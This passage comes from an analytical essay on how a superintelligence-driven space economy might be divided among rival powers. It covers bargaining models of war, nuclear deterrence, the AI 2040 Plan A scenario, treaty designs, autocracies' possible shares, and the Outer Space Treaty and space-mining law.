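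Even a rich country might not be able to buy access to space. Kokotajlo expects a leader that wants the stars for itself to refuse to sell the machines needed to reach them. Davidson thinks a country with enough money could buy the AI and equipment to develop its own machines. If Kokotajlo is right, lagging countries will have to bargain with something other than money.

### What a lagging power could threaten

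A country could withhold something that the leader needs. Davidson's example is the chip-machine maker ASML, which could refuse to work with the leading AI developer, wait six months for the second-best developer to catch up, and work with it instead. Kokotajlo thinks the leader could get around ASML by hiring its suppliers. Davidson replies that ASML's factories contain many years' worth of those suppliers' output, so replacing the factories would take months even with much better AI. This leverage lasts only until the leader finds a substitute, so a country has to use it early.

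The lagging countries could also threaten sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for dominance through AI. They consider such sabotage relatively easy. Early space industry would also be vulnerable, since launch sites are large, fragile and impossible to hide.

The most serious threat is nuclear. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that as long as deterrence holds, a state with a large lead in AI may not be able to dominate a nuclear-armed rival completely. Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, names the United States and Russia as countries with enough weapons to destroy the planet. Russia produces only a few per cent of the world's output,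 so its arsenal gives it far more leverage than its economy does. An autocracy in that position might be able to demand a much larger share of space than its share of the world economy.

Analysts disagree about whether AI will leave second strikes intact. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. The leader might then build enough hardware to make destroying a rival's arsenal realistic, and countries with weaker AI would struggle to respond in time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns of AI that can find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or a missile defence that nothing gets through. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that weapons used to improve slowly enough for rivals to protect their ability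 to retaliate. But Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, stress that a leader would have to get a lot right to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation to less than a disaster, since a few surviving warheads could be disastrous.

A secure nuclear arsenal protects a country's homeland better than its claims in space. A government that threatened nuclear war over uninhabited asteroids would also be threatening its own destruction, so the leading power might not believe it. The threat becomes more believable if the government expects to lose its independence because of the leading power's space industry.

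### What each side could get without fighting

A lagging power's threats are useful only if they lead to a better deal. The standard model of this kind of bargaining comes from the political scientist James Fearon, who asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rational states fight when war is costly and both sides would be better off agreeing to the likely result in advance.

In the simplest version, two states are dividing a prize. If they fight, the leader wins all of it with probability p and otherwise gets nothing. War costs the leader c₁ and the rival c₂, both measured as fractions of the prize. The leader therefore expects p − c₁ from fighting, and the rival expects 1 − p − c₂. If x is the leader's share in a peaceful settlement, both sides prefer the settlement to war whenever

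p − c₁ < x < p + c₂

If the leader would get 60% of the resources on average by fighting, and war would make each side lose the equivalent of 10% of the total, both would rather accept any split that gives the leader between 50% and 70% than fight. The range depends on the odds of winning and on how much each side would lose by fighting.

| Leader's average share from war, before costs | Cost of war to each side | Leader's share in a peaceful settlement |
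|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 50–70% |
| 90% | 10% | 80–100% |
| 60% | 1% | 59–61% |
| 90% | 40% | 50–100% |

Bargaining can prevent a war without making the shares equal. When a leader would win 90% by fighting, a rival can get at most 20% in a peaceful settlement and might get almost nothing. Bargaining also doesn't keep shares in line with the size of each economy. If a country with 60% of world output has a 90% chance of winning a war, the bargain will reflect the 90%, and the country will get well over 60% of the resources without fighting. Shares stay close to economic strength only if military strength does too, which depends on how quickly technology spreads.

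The model also does not determine where in the range the two sides will settle. A leader that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer can hold its rival to the smallest share it would accept, taking 70% for itself in the first example.

The prospect of a destructive war makes more settlements possible, but it doesn't necessarily favour the weaker side. In the last row, the leader would accept an even split to avoid war, while the rival would accept getting nothing. The result depends on which side is more willing to risk war, which could favour a reckless autocrat.

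Fearon measures the losses from war relative to what is at stake. A ruler who cares about owning galaxies may see even a ruinous war on Earth as a small loss compared with what could be won, so the range of divisions both sides would accept narrows towards their odds of winning a war. A ruler who cares only about the next few decades might give up every galaxy to avoid a war.

Rivals may both prefer a wide range of settlements to war. Space is easy to divide, unlike the Spanish throne in the dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War. Rulers may also prefer a certain share to a gamble on winning everything. If both rulers consider four times the territory only twice as good, a leader with a 60% chance of victory would accept as little as 36% of the territory instead of fighting, and its rival would accept as little as 16%. Any settlement giving the leader between 36% and 84% would then be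 better for both than war, even if the war destroyed nothing.

### When the balance of power is shifting

Fearon's simple model describes a single bargain between states whose strength is fixed. But the leader in an AI race might be getting stronger every month. If so, it will have a reason to demand more later, whatever it agrees to today, and no higher authority can stop it. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides but one of them can't be trusted to keep it.

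Suppose that the leader has a 60% chance of winning a war now and will have a 90% chance later, and that war costs each side 10% of the prize. A rival that fights now can expect 30%, its 40% chance of winning minus the cost. If it waits, the leader will be able to demand everything, because by then the rival will expect to gain nothing by fighting. The leader could try to buy peace by giving the rival everything available now, but nearly all the prize lies in the future. If what is available now is worth less than 30% of the total to the rival, the rival does better to attack. In Fearon's model, with the cost written as a fraction of the whole prize, it attacks when

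δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)

p₁ and p₂ are the leader's chances of winning before and after the shift, c is the rival's losses from war, and δ is how much the rival values each period compared with the one before. With these numbers, the rival attacks if δ is above 0.7. A government that thinks mostly about the near future has a lower δ, so the leader could buy it off with a generous payment now.

The rival in this model attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, not because it fears invasion. Fearon sees the same motive in 1914, when German leaders risked a general war partly because they feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war even when both sides know everything about each other. A very fast AI-driven boom could produce such a shift.

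An advantage in striking first makes peace harder still. If the leader would win 70% of the time by attacking first but only 40% of the time if its rival did, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the resources by fighting, no settlement is stable. Each side would want at least what it could expect from a surprise attack, which is 60% for the leader and 50% for the rival, and those shares add up to more than 100%. Powell adds that even a stable balance can fail if deterring an attack year after year comes to cost more than trying to eliminate the threat.

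Fearon suggests that a rising state could reduce the risk of war by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. Similarly, European powers used to expect a state that gained territory to let the others make gains too, so that they had less reason to attack it. An AI leader could share chips, AI systems or space factories with its rivals. The rivals would not have to trust its promises, because they would already have the means to build on their own. This would also keep shares close to where they started, because the leader would give up part of the lead that would otherwise increase its share.

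Dividing space gradually could help too. Territory can be a source of power, so a concession can lead to further demands. Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands in 1939 partly because it thought he would use them to press for more, and this led to a war both sides wanted to avoid. Fearon's work suggests that fighting becomes rational only if even the smallest possible concession would greatly change the odds of victory. Two powers could add collectors around the Sun in small, matching batches, so that no single step gave either a decisive edge. The steps would stay small only if neither power could double its fleet before the other noticed.

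### Promises and misjudgements

A leader that wanted to keep its advantage could instead promise not to abuse it. Patell and Guest study how the United States might convince its adversaries that it would not use AI to threaten their survival. Spending money would not be enough to show good intentions, because an aggressive state would spend it too if that kept its rivals from attacking until it was strong enough to dominate them. A damaged reputation might not deter a country that no longer needed anyone's cooperation. The leader could put assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its word, but after an economic boom, a sum that is very large today might seem trivial. It could also build AI systems that refused to help attack other countries, but nobody yet knows how to make such refusals reliable, or how to prove to an adversary that there is no secret system that would help.

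Intentions can also change. A government that is sincere today may have different leaders by the time it is powerful enough to break its promise, or the same leaders may want more once they can have it. An autocracy would probably find it harder to reassure others, because it has no independent courts or opposition to hold the ruler to an agreement. Patell and Guest are more hopeful when a rival isn't sure that the leading power will gain a decisive advantage, or expects to catch up eventually. The promise then only has to be believable for a while, and only enough to make war look worse.

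But a leader could keep a promise to respect other countries' survival and still take almost everything beyond the Earth. An autocracy that reassured other countries about their borders might end up with a larger share of space than one that frightened them into resisting.

Bargaining can also fail because the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose the leader expects to win 90% of the prize by fighting, while its rival thinks the leader would win only 60%. If each also expects losses from fighting worth 10% of the prize, the leader will demand at least 80% and the rival will concede at most 70%. They can't resolve the disagreement just by sharing their estimates, because each gains by exaggerating its strength, and revealing a secret advantage may destroy it. Fearon gives the example of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, in which Japan knew that its army was better than Russia believed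 but could not prove this without revealing how it planned to win.

Strength in AI is especially hard to judge from outside. Delaney points out in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show which algorithms it is running, and that a developer may keep its best models to itself. Delaney thinks a country that alone had superintelligence would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage, while a commenter who had studied the question put the chance below 10%. Governments could easily disagree as widely about that chance.

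Better information would not always keep the peace. By Powell's account, Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain of Hitler's aims and concluding that it could not accept them. A government that badly underestimates AI may never make demands. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely. They would also miss their chance to bargain for a share of space.

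## The case for dividing space by treaty

A government that did take superintelligence seriously could try to settle the division of space before any power was strong enough to dictate it. A treaty would insure each power against losing the race to superintelligence, and like other insurance, it has to be arranged before the outcome is known. Two powers will agree to it only while both think they might lose.

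Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which the United States and China each start with 10 units of resources and an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. The essay assumes that each government values every tenfold increase in resources equally. The gamble is then worth the same to each government as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would prefer an even split, which would give them 5,000 each.

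The same assumption determines the smallest share a power would accept in place of its chances in the race:

smallest acceptable share = N^(p − 1)

If the winner would get 10,000 times as much as the loser, a power with an even chance of winning would settle for 1% of the resources. One with a 90% chance would want at least 40%, and one with a 99% chance would want at least 91%. Both sides could still accept an even split until one side's chance of winning reaches about 92%. Forethought concludes that waiting hurts both sides on average, because the gains from a deal shrink as it becomes clearer who would win.

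The case for a treaty depends on how rulers value resources. A ruler who thinks twice as many galaxies are twice as good has no reason to prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble with the same expected share, so the only reason to bargain is to avoid the losses of war, as in Fearon's simplest model. An early treaty should therefore appeal most to governments that mainly want to be safe and rich, and least to rulers who want to spread an ideology across the universe.

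Forethought thinks dividing space would also benefit everyone else. A single autocrat who controlled everything could impose one set of values on people with nowhere else to go. If even two political systems survived, people could compare them, and the two might trade to their mutual benefit.

### Holding the balance until the division

The most detailed proposal comes from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*. In July 2026 it released Plan A, a scenario by Kokotajlo and five co-authors in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Its proposals for space are in an epilogue and a separate supplement.

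Plan A first keeps the two powers roughly level, then divides space once superintelligence exists, so it does not rely on them agreeing to a division while they are still unsure who would win. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes how this would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the AI chip supply and track down an estimated 98.5% of existing chips. They move these to data centres that each side can inspect, then raise the permitted level of AI ability in both countries at the same rate. They also confine AI-driven industry to special economic zones that all parties monitor.

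Those zones matter for the eventual division of space because unequal growth could upset the balance within a few years. Alexander imagines the American economy growing by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%. After ten years, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise about ninefold. If the two countries started at 25% and 20% of world output, the United States would finish with 92% of their combined output, leaving China with little to bargain with.

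The balance can't last indefinitely. The AI Futures Project estimates that if China hid the missing 1.5% of chips and trained a military AI on them, it would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Better chips and algorithms would make secret projects easier each year. Alexander therefore thinks the two powers have to get what they want from the agreement within a decade or two.

In the scenario, humans hand ultimate control of dangerous powers, such as launching nuclear weapons, to AI systems in about 2040, when they are confident that these systems share human aims. Human leaders, including China's, continue to make everyday policy. Superintelligent AI then helps governments plan the settlement of space, and delegates advised by AI assistants negotiate a treaty. Alexander says the team moved this material out of the main text because it feared that discussing which kind of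 auction should allocate galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

### Who would receive the claims

*AI 2040 Plan A* gives claims to people as well as to their governments. In a discussion of the scenario, one commenter estimates that each person would get, on average, about a ten-billionth of everything within reach. Ord counts 20 billion galaxies within reach, so each person's share would be about two galaxies.

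*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a critique, gives the fullest published account of the rules. It reports that owners can sell their claims to each other, including in exchange for property on Earth. The supplement considers a waiting period before sales, though it calls even that somewhat paternalistic. It also considers releasing space in stages, with 10% of the resources allotted immediately, another 10% after a century, another 10% after a millennium, and so on. One plan reserves 10% for people who have behaved altruistically. Universal rights, including bans on slavery and torture, apply to all settlements, whoever owns them.

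By Ord's figures, releasing space this slowly would mean losing almost no territory for many thousands of years, but it would work only if nobody launched early.

The supplement also warns against dividing space according to bargaining power. If people expect that, they will spend the intelligence explosion (the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development) competing for power instead of cooperating to make it safe. A treaty that allotted space by economic output on some future date would have the same effect, since every government would race to grow its economy before then. Using output from a past date would avoid this.

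### An autocracy's share under different rules

Governments might still insist on receiving the claims themselves. The formula for allotting them would then determine how much an autocracy got. China has about 1.4 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people and produces about a sixth of world output at market exchange rates, or a fifth after adjusting for local prices. North Korea has some 26 million people. It publishes no reliable accounts, but its economy probably produces around $30 billion a year, or 0.03% of world output.

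The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which rates political systems, counted 91 autocracies among 179 countries in its 2025 report. They had 72% of the world's people. Their combined output is roughly a third of the world total at market exchange rates and closer to half after adjusting for price differences between countries.

| How states receive claims | China | North Korea | All autocracies |
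|---|---|---|---|
| By population | 17%, or 3.4 billion galaxies | 0.3%, or 60 million galaxies | 72% |
| By economic output | 17–20%, or 3.4–4 billion galaxies | 0.03%, or 6 million galaxies | Roughly 33–50% |
| Equally per state | 0.6%, or 110 million galaxies | 0.6%, or 110 million galaxies | 51% |

China would get about the same share of space whether it were divided by population or by economic output, so it would have little reason to hold out for either rule. An equal division among states would cut China's share by a factor of about 30 and give North Korea nearly 20 times what it would get under a division by output. It would also reward countries for splitting up. China and the United States would each be unlikely to accept an equal share of 0.6% when they could expect far more from a race.

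The last column overstates what dictators would get. V-Dem's definition of autocracy is much broader than rule by one person or a small group, and 56 of the 91 countries hold multiparty elections that fall short of its standard for democracy. India is one of these, and if it counted as a democracy, the autocracies' share by population would fall from 72% to about 54%. The remaining autocracies would also hold their claims separately, and many of them are rivals.

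No autocracy would get most of space under any of these rules, and the largest single share would be about a fifth. Without a treaty, an autocracy might get more or less than that, depending on whether it would have won. Under the contest formula, a regime with 20% of the strength would get less than 0.1% of the resources in a winner-takes-most contest. A treaty based on population would raise that regime's share to 17% if it had China's population. If the same regime had been on course to take 90%, the treaty would reduce its share to 17%.

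### Claims held by individuals

If claims belonged to individuals, 72% of them would initially go to people living in V-Dem's autocracies, but the rulers of those countries would not automatically control them. A ruler's share would be

ruler's share = country's share of world population × fraction of its citizens' claims that the ruler controls

If the Chinese government controlled half of its citizens' claims, it would have about 8.5% of the reachable universe. If it could tax, confiscate or direct the use of all the claims, it would have the same 17% as if the treaty had given them to the state. A government as repressive as North Korea's could presumably make its citizens sign over all of theirs. Individual ownership would therefore limit autocracies only if somebody outside the country guaranteed that citizens could use or sell their claims without their government's permission, or emigrate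 and take the claims with them.

Sales could also give an autocracy a larger share than its population would justify. Suppose people valued all 20 billion galaxies at about $500 trillion in total, roughly the value of everything they own today. Each galaxy would then cost $25,000, and a government could buy 0.2% of them for $1 trillion. If impatient owners sold for a hundredth of that price, the same money would buy 20%, more than China's allotment by population. Heavy buying would push the price up, but a government that bought quietly and early might acquire a lot before that happened.

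Russia's experience in the 1990s suggests that people might well sell too cheaply. As Forethought recounts, the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about stock markets, so they sold almost at once for very little, and a few insiders ended up with most of the wealth.

A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* expects the opposite, because giving everyone a claim would put so much new property on the market that there might not be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell, even among people with little interest in space. In Alexander's summary, Plan A also has the American government pay each citizen a yearly dividend that rises to $1.6 million by 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. People with that income would not need to sell their claims to buy food. But citizens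 of a dictatorship might never receive such a dividend, and their own government could be the only buyer allowed to bid for their claims.

### Whether a treaty would make a dictatorship permanent

Even a modest share of space could put an enormous number of people under a dictatorship. If the treaty let China do as it liked with 17% of the reachable universe, a dictator or a succession of dictators might govern several billion galaxies for as long as anyone lived in them. By one rough estimate, as many as 10⁵² people could eventually live under such a regime. Existing dictatorships face foreign pressure, revolts and the ruler's death. An enforceable treaty would remove the foreign pressure, and loyal AI might protect the regime against the other two threats.

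Plan A might add to the danger. The AI systems that take ultimate control in 2040 are supposed to prevent coups and nuclear attacks while leaving ordinary government to existing leaders. In China, a system that reliably stopped coups might also protect the Communist Party from being overthrown. That would depend largely on whether its designers had told it to distinguish a coup from a popular uprising.

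Refusing a treaty, however, would not guarantee that dictators stay out of space. Suppose that without a treaty, a single power would take everything, and that China has a 30% chance of being that power. A treaty giving China 17% of space would then cut its expected share from 30% to 17%. If China's chance were only 5%, the same treaty would more than triple its expected share. On this measure, people who fear Chinese rule should want the treaty only if they think China has more than a 17% chance of taking everything.

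The other rivals might not stay democratic either. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, William MacAskill lists preventing autocracy after AGI among the most important ways to keep humanity's options open. He argues that no single country should become dominant, because even a democracy could well turn autocratic once its government no longer needs its people's labour to run the economy or fight wars. If he is right, the risk of a dictator taking everything is larger than China's chance of winning, which strengthens the case for dividing space.

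A treaty and a race also differ in risk, which expected shares don't measure. A treaty makes it nearly certain that autocrats will rule some of the universe, while a race might leave them with none. Someone who finds any permanent dictatorship on that scale intolerable could therefore prefer the race, while someone more afraid of losing everything would prefer the treaty. The choice also depends on what a dictator would do with the territory. One who wanted only safety and luxury might leave nearly all of it unused, but one with an ideology to spread might fill it with people forced to live by it.

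Staged release would reduce the danger without denying China a share. If China received 17% of each release, it would get only 1.7% of the total in the first round. The regime would have to survive for a century to receive the next 1.7%, and for a millennium to receive the one after that. Other countries could make later releases conditional on how the regime had treated people in the earlier ones, if they were still strong enough to withhold them.

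### Freezing today's inequality

If people can sell their claims, the rich could also buy more of them and so preserve present differences in wealth, as the epilogue to Plan A acknowledges. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* accepts that the poorest people in that future would be rich by today's standards but objects to making their relative poverty permanent. It argues that extra galaxies, unlike extra houses, which soon stop making a person happier, supply energy that could keep someone alive and thinking for longer. On this argument, a person with one galaxy might die a thousand times sooner than a person with a thousand because of who happened to have money when AGI arrived.

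Expecting such a future could make the present more dangerous. People who believe that their wealth when AGI arrives will fix their position permanently have a reason to grab what they can, take reckless risks and oppose any safety measure that might delay their payoff. According to the critique, reserving 10% for altruists probably wouldn't change this much. Most people who fear permanent poverty will try to get rich rather than try to be good and hope for a prize, and those who do compete for the prize will learn to satisfy whatever measure of altruism the judges use.

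One remedy is to make the shares inalienable, so that nobody could sell them, lease them or borrow against them for a thousand years. Most countries already ban people from selling their organs, and Americans can't sign away their Social Security benefits. Inalienable shares would stop a rich autocracy from buying up other people's galaxies, though not from taking control of its own citizens' shares. They would also prevent some trades that both sides wanted. According to the critique, this is a reasonable tradeoff, and nearly everyone would probably find some use for a share, even if only by mining it and sending the output home.

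Another remedy is to divide space in rounds, leaving most of it for later. The critique suggests sharing out everything within 1,000 light years now, and each further shell of 1,000 light years through some future contest or civic process. The first round would not cover the whole Milky Way, and reaching the edge of the reachable universe would take 16.5 million rounds. An unfair rule could therefore do only limited damage before someone corrected it. But a power that did well in the early rounds could use its gains to win later ones, so the rules would have to offset that advantage.

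If later rounds allocated shares by population, people might also copy themselves to increase their share. Treating all copies of a person as one claimant would address this, but people could still raise large numbers of loyal children, and a government could encourage this on a national scale. Using each country's population on a date before the treaty would prevent this in the first round, but after a thousand years those figures would bear little relation to the living population.

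Forethought looks for a middle ground between free sale of claims and a complete ban. A cap could limit how much any one owner may hold, or let people trade away no more than 10% of their claims. Courts, perhaps with help from AI, could cancel agreements that were clearly foolish when made. A cap on holdings would restrain an autocracy most, if inspectors could tell when several owners were fronts for the same government.

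### Bans on slavery, torture and perhaps indoctrination

Universal rights would limit what a ruler could do with an allotted share, but someone would first have to define those rights. The space supplement acknowledges that even superintelligent AI might need to think hard about what counts as slavery or torture. To define torture, for example, it would have to know which experiences are bad for the one who has them, and whether a bad experience is acceptable when it is a necessary part of a very good life.

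This led one commenter to ask why the delegates should negotiate a treaty before their AI advisers had worked out what an ideal civilisation would look like. A member of the Plan A team replied in *AI 2040 Plan A* that handing most such questions to AI was probably right, and that the particular rules were there mainly to make the scenario concrete. The team member also accepted that AI might not become good at philosophy by default. If it didn't, the delegates could write a permanent treaty based on bad moral advice.

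Well-defined bans would still allow a great deal of repression. A ruler could obey them while raising every child to worship the state, and those children might never think of leaving. Several people in the same discussion worried about religious and political fanatics receiving large parts of the universe. Defenders of the plan answered that settlements could be required to let people leave, and that no culture would stay the same for long. One doubted that dogmatic settlers would keep the same beliefs for more than a few thousand years, and thought their beliefs would probably change within a few hundred.

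That reply relies on history, in which parents and priests had no superhuman help. A critic pointed out that a believer could ask an AI assistant to keep him faithful forever. Others might copy him to prove their devotion, so the practice could spread without anyone planning it. The defender conceded that some of this would happen but expected it to affect only a small part of the universe, and suggested a rule against permanent commitments by people who don't understand what they are giving up. An autocracy could go further by installing such assistants in every home, and a right to leave would then protect only the people who still wanted to leave.

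The main defence of Plan A's tolerance is that the alternative is an open struggle over whose values will rule the future. Europeans once fought wars over religion, each side convinced that the other's victory would be terrible, and eventually found it better to tolerate each other. Critics offered an alternative called coherent extrapolated volition, in which AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, rather than on what they want now. Nobody would then have to give a galaxy to a fanatic and hope he used it well. But a treaty would need to explain the idea in a paragraph that an ordinary intelligent reader would accept as fair, and its supporters have trouble doing so. A ruler is also unlikely to sign an agreement that lets an AI overrule him on the grounds that he would change his mind after a thousand years of thought.

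### Whether the powers would sign and comply

Alexander thinks China might accept Plan A because it is behind in AI and would gain from an enforced tie. American consent is harder to explain. In the scenario, the United States gives up its lead because it fears losing control of AI altogether. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) reports the objection that this ignores the many Americans who see foreign authoritarianism itself as the existential threat. Those Americans would presumably object even more to giving the Chinese government billions of galaxies than to sharing control of chips.

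A treaty could also follow the balance of power so closely that it would hardly be worth signing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes this criticism of Plan A's arrangements for AI. Real agreements, such as the World Trade Organization's procedure for settling disputes, are meant to produce results that differ from what the strongest party could impose. If the United States and China only turn their relative strength into formal rights, weaker countries have little reason to join. In Plan A, other countries take part as observers with almost no vote, in return for a share of the wealth from AI. Still, even such a treaty would help countries avoid testing the balance of power through conflict.

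Keeping the agreement would be harder than signing it, because of the commitment problem that Fearon describes. Forethought's first suggestion is that both powers grow at the same pace and punish small violations as they occur. This works if each can see what the other is doing, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about the future. They might even agree to remain vulnerable to each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited defences against nuclear missiles. The arrangement would fail if one side could develop a breakthrough in secret.

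AI might make promises more believable. Each power could put part of its forces under an AI system that would punish any violation, or damage its owner's assets if the owner broke the treaty. The other side would still need to confirm that the system did what its owner claimed. Alternatively, both powers could help build an impartial military force under AI systems bound to the treaty. Capturing that force would be extremely valuable, so both governments would have to be very sure that neither had hidden a way to control it. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some combination of these methods would work, but recognises that leaders might find them too strange to trust.

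*Plan A by AI 2040* expects the treaty to become more stable over time. AI would be poor at enforcing it at first but would become much better, and reliable lie detectors would make it hard for officials to hide cheating, since refusing a test would expose them. The early years would therefore be the most dangerous, when an autocracy could still hide a project and had the most to gain from a surprise. Enforcing the treaty between stars would pose a separate problem because an inspector's report could take years to arrive.

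Some critics think the discussion assumes too much continuity. *On owning galaxies* finds it absurd to expect that shares in an AI company will one day buy moons and galaxies, and blames the idea on a lack of imagination. One commenter replied that AI developers will probably keep telling their systems to obey the law and defer to the company's board, and may have little time to change this before superintelligence arrives. Property rights could then survive long enough to matter. But a claim to a distant galaxy is valuable only if later powers are willing to respect it. If early buyers paid almost nothing, whoever held power a thousand years later might well declare the sale unfair and cancel it.

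### Temporary rules and later decisions

In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill recommends a more cautious approach than a final division. He would delay decisions about governing space, make any new global arrangements explicitly temporary, and slow the intelligence explosion. A government that followed this advice might agree not to send settlers beyond the solar system for some decades, so that people who understood the question of ownership better could settle it.

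Governments could begin preparing now even if they delay the decision. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, calls for early work on a legal framework for property claims beyond the Earth. Governments could also sign a treaty now that would take effect only if an intelligence explosion began. Signing would be a small concession while most officials doubted that an explosion would happen, and each side would still be uncertain enough about the outcome to want insurance. Agreeing on what should trigger the treaty would be difficult, because a country that was pulling ahead would have good reason to deny that the explosion had started.

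A delay also does not by itself preserve the balance of power. If one country outgrew the others during a moratorium on settlement, it would negotiate from a stronger position afterwards. Delay is therefore safest when something else, such as Plan A's monitored economic zones, keeps the powers similarly strong in the meantime.

Forethought proposes a compromise in which the first treaty covers only resources that people are likely to use within about 20 years, with a promise to negotiate again near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be, and this may have made agreement possible. But a fixed term gives both sides a reason to race for a stronger position as the end approaches, and the treaty might collapse before it expires. A power that expected to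 be stronger in 20 years would prefer the short treaty, while its rival would want a longer one.

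## What space law lets a state claim, and whether it would hold

Any new treaty would have to deal with the existing one from 1967, which forbids states to own any part of space. According to the encyclopedia entry *Outer Space Treaty*, 118 countries have accepted the ban. Many governments and writers conclude that space is a commons, which everyone may use and nobody may own. If they are right, neither an autocracy nor its rivals can lawfully claim any of the reachable universe. But a power's share depends on what it controls, and the law restricts control much less than it restricts ownership.

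### What the 1967 treaty permits and forbids

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty leaves every state free to explore and use space and to access all areas of celestial bodies. States are supposed to do this for the benefit of all countries, but the article doesn't limit how much one state may use or specify how to share the benefit.

Under the rule of non-appropriation in Article II, no state may make space or a celestial body its own by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means." The ban has no distance limit, so it covers distant galaxies as well as the Moon. It also rules out an old way of acquiring unowned land. Russia's *Submission on the Mandate and Purpose of the Working Group*, a paper for a United Nations body, explains that on Earth a state could base a claim to such land on "continuous and peaceful effective control" over a long period. Russia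 argues that this cannot work in space because space belongs to everyone in common. On that view, a regime that had mined Mercury for 10,000 years would have no better title to it than when it landed.

Article VI makes each government responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them. This bears on a possible loophole, because Article II mentions only "national" appropriation. Rand Simberg of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, has argued that private owners may therefore claim what states cannot, according to Common Wealth's *Star Wars* (2025), a report written to persuade the political left to defend the commons. But a private title to an asteroid is worth little unless a government will enforce it, and a government that kept foreigners off it for a citizen would be hard to distinguish from one that had annexed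 it. If the loophole exists, an autocracy could also use it by setting up a nominally private company.

Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, a state keeps jurisdiction over the spacecraft on its registry, and an object's owner still owns it when it is in space or on another world, even if it was built there. A state can therefore own a factory on the Moon but not the ground under it. Expansion by self-replicating machines consists largely of building factories, so a leading power might find this right nearly as useful as a right to territory.

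Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to act with due regard for the interests of others. A state that expects its plans to interfere harmfully with another's activities must consult before going ahead, but the other state cannot veto them.

The Outer Space Treaty creates no court or inspection body. An amendment binds only the states that accept it, and under Article XVI any state can leave a year after giving written notice. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, machines do most of the dismantling of Mercury in the last four years. A state that gave notice just before those four years began would be outside the treaty for the last three.

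Leaving the treaty might not end every obligation. *Race for Space Law*, an article by Ari for the newsletter ChinaTalk, explains that states can create binding custom by behaving consistently in the belief that the law requires it. If non-appropriation has become such a custom, a state that withdrew from the treaty and annexed Mercury would still be breaking the law. This would strengthen its rivals' legal case but give them no new means of stopping it.

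### Owning the ore without owning the ground

The treaty's most important gap concerns mining. A state may not appropriate an asteroid, but the text does not settle whether it may own the metal, ice or gas it extracts from one.

On a narrow reading, Article II bans only territorial claims, and a miner owns ore as a trawler's crew owns fish caught in international waters. On a wide reading, the ban also covers whatever the miner digs up. Ari thinks early drafts of the treaty suggest that its negotiators intended the wide reading, but practice has been closer to the narrow one. The rocks that Neil Armstrong brought back in 1969 became NASA's property, and in 1973 President Nixon had pieces sent to 135 foreign heads of state. Ari doubts that these gifts created customary law, because Nixon probably did not think the law required them. Governments that let astronauts keep small samples also did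 not thereby agree to the taking of whole asteroids.

Developing countries tried to strengthen the rules with the Moon Agreement of 1979, which makes the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind. When mining is about to become feasible, the parties must set up an international regime to manage it and share the proceeds. The agreement also applies to the rest of the solar system, but not to other stars. However, Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025), which favours private enterprise in space, points out that the agreement's ban on ownership covers natural resources "in place", which could mean that ore belongs to the miner once it has left the ground.

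The Moon Agreement has had little effect because so few states joined. Common Wealth counted 17 parties in 2025, after Saudi Arabia withdrew, and calls it effectively a dead letter. The L5 Society, an American group that promoted space settlement, campaigned against the agreement in 1980. The United States stayed out, and the other spacefaring powers then did too.

The United States adopted the narrow reading in the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015. The act supports American citizens' rights to resources they recover in space, while stating that the United States claims no sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. Russia objects that no country's law can extend to places outside its jurisdiction. Still, Ari notes that if enough states copy such laws and act on them, the practice could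 eventually become customary international law.

The Artemis Accords spread the same reading through diplomacy. The United States and seven partners launched them in 2020 as non-binding principles for civil exploration of the Moon, Mars and other bodies. Signatories affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". Common Wealth reports that a country must accept the principles to take part in NASA's lunar programme. Latvia and Jordan brought the total to 63 signatories in April 2026, according to a NASA notice reproduced in El Dispensador's *Principles for a Safe, Peaceful, and Prosperous Future in Space* (2026).

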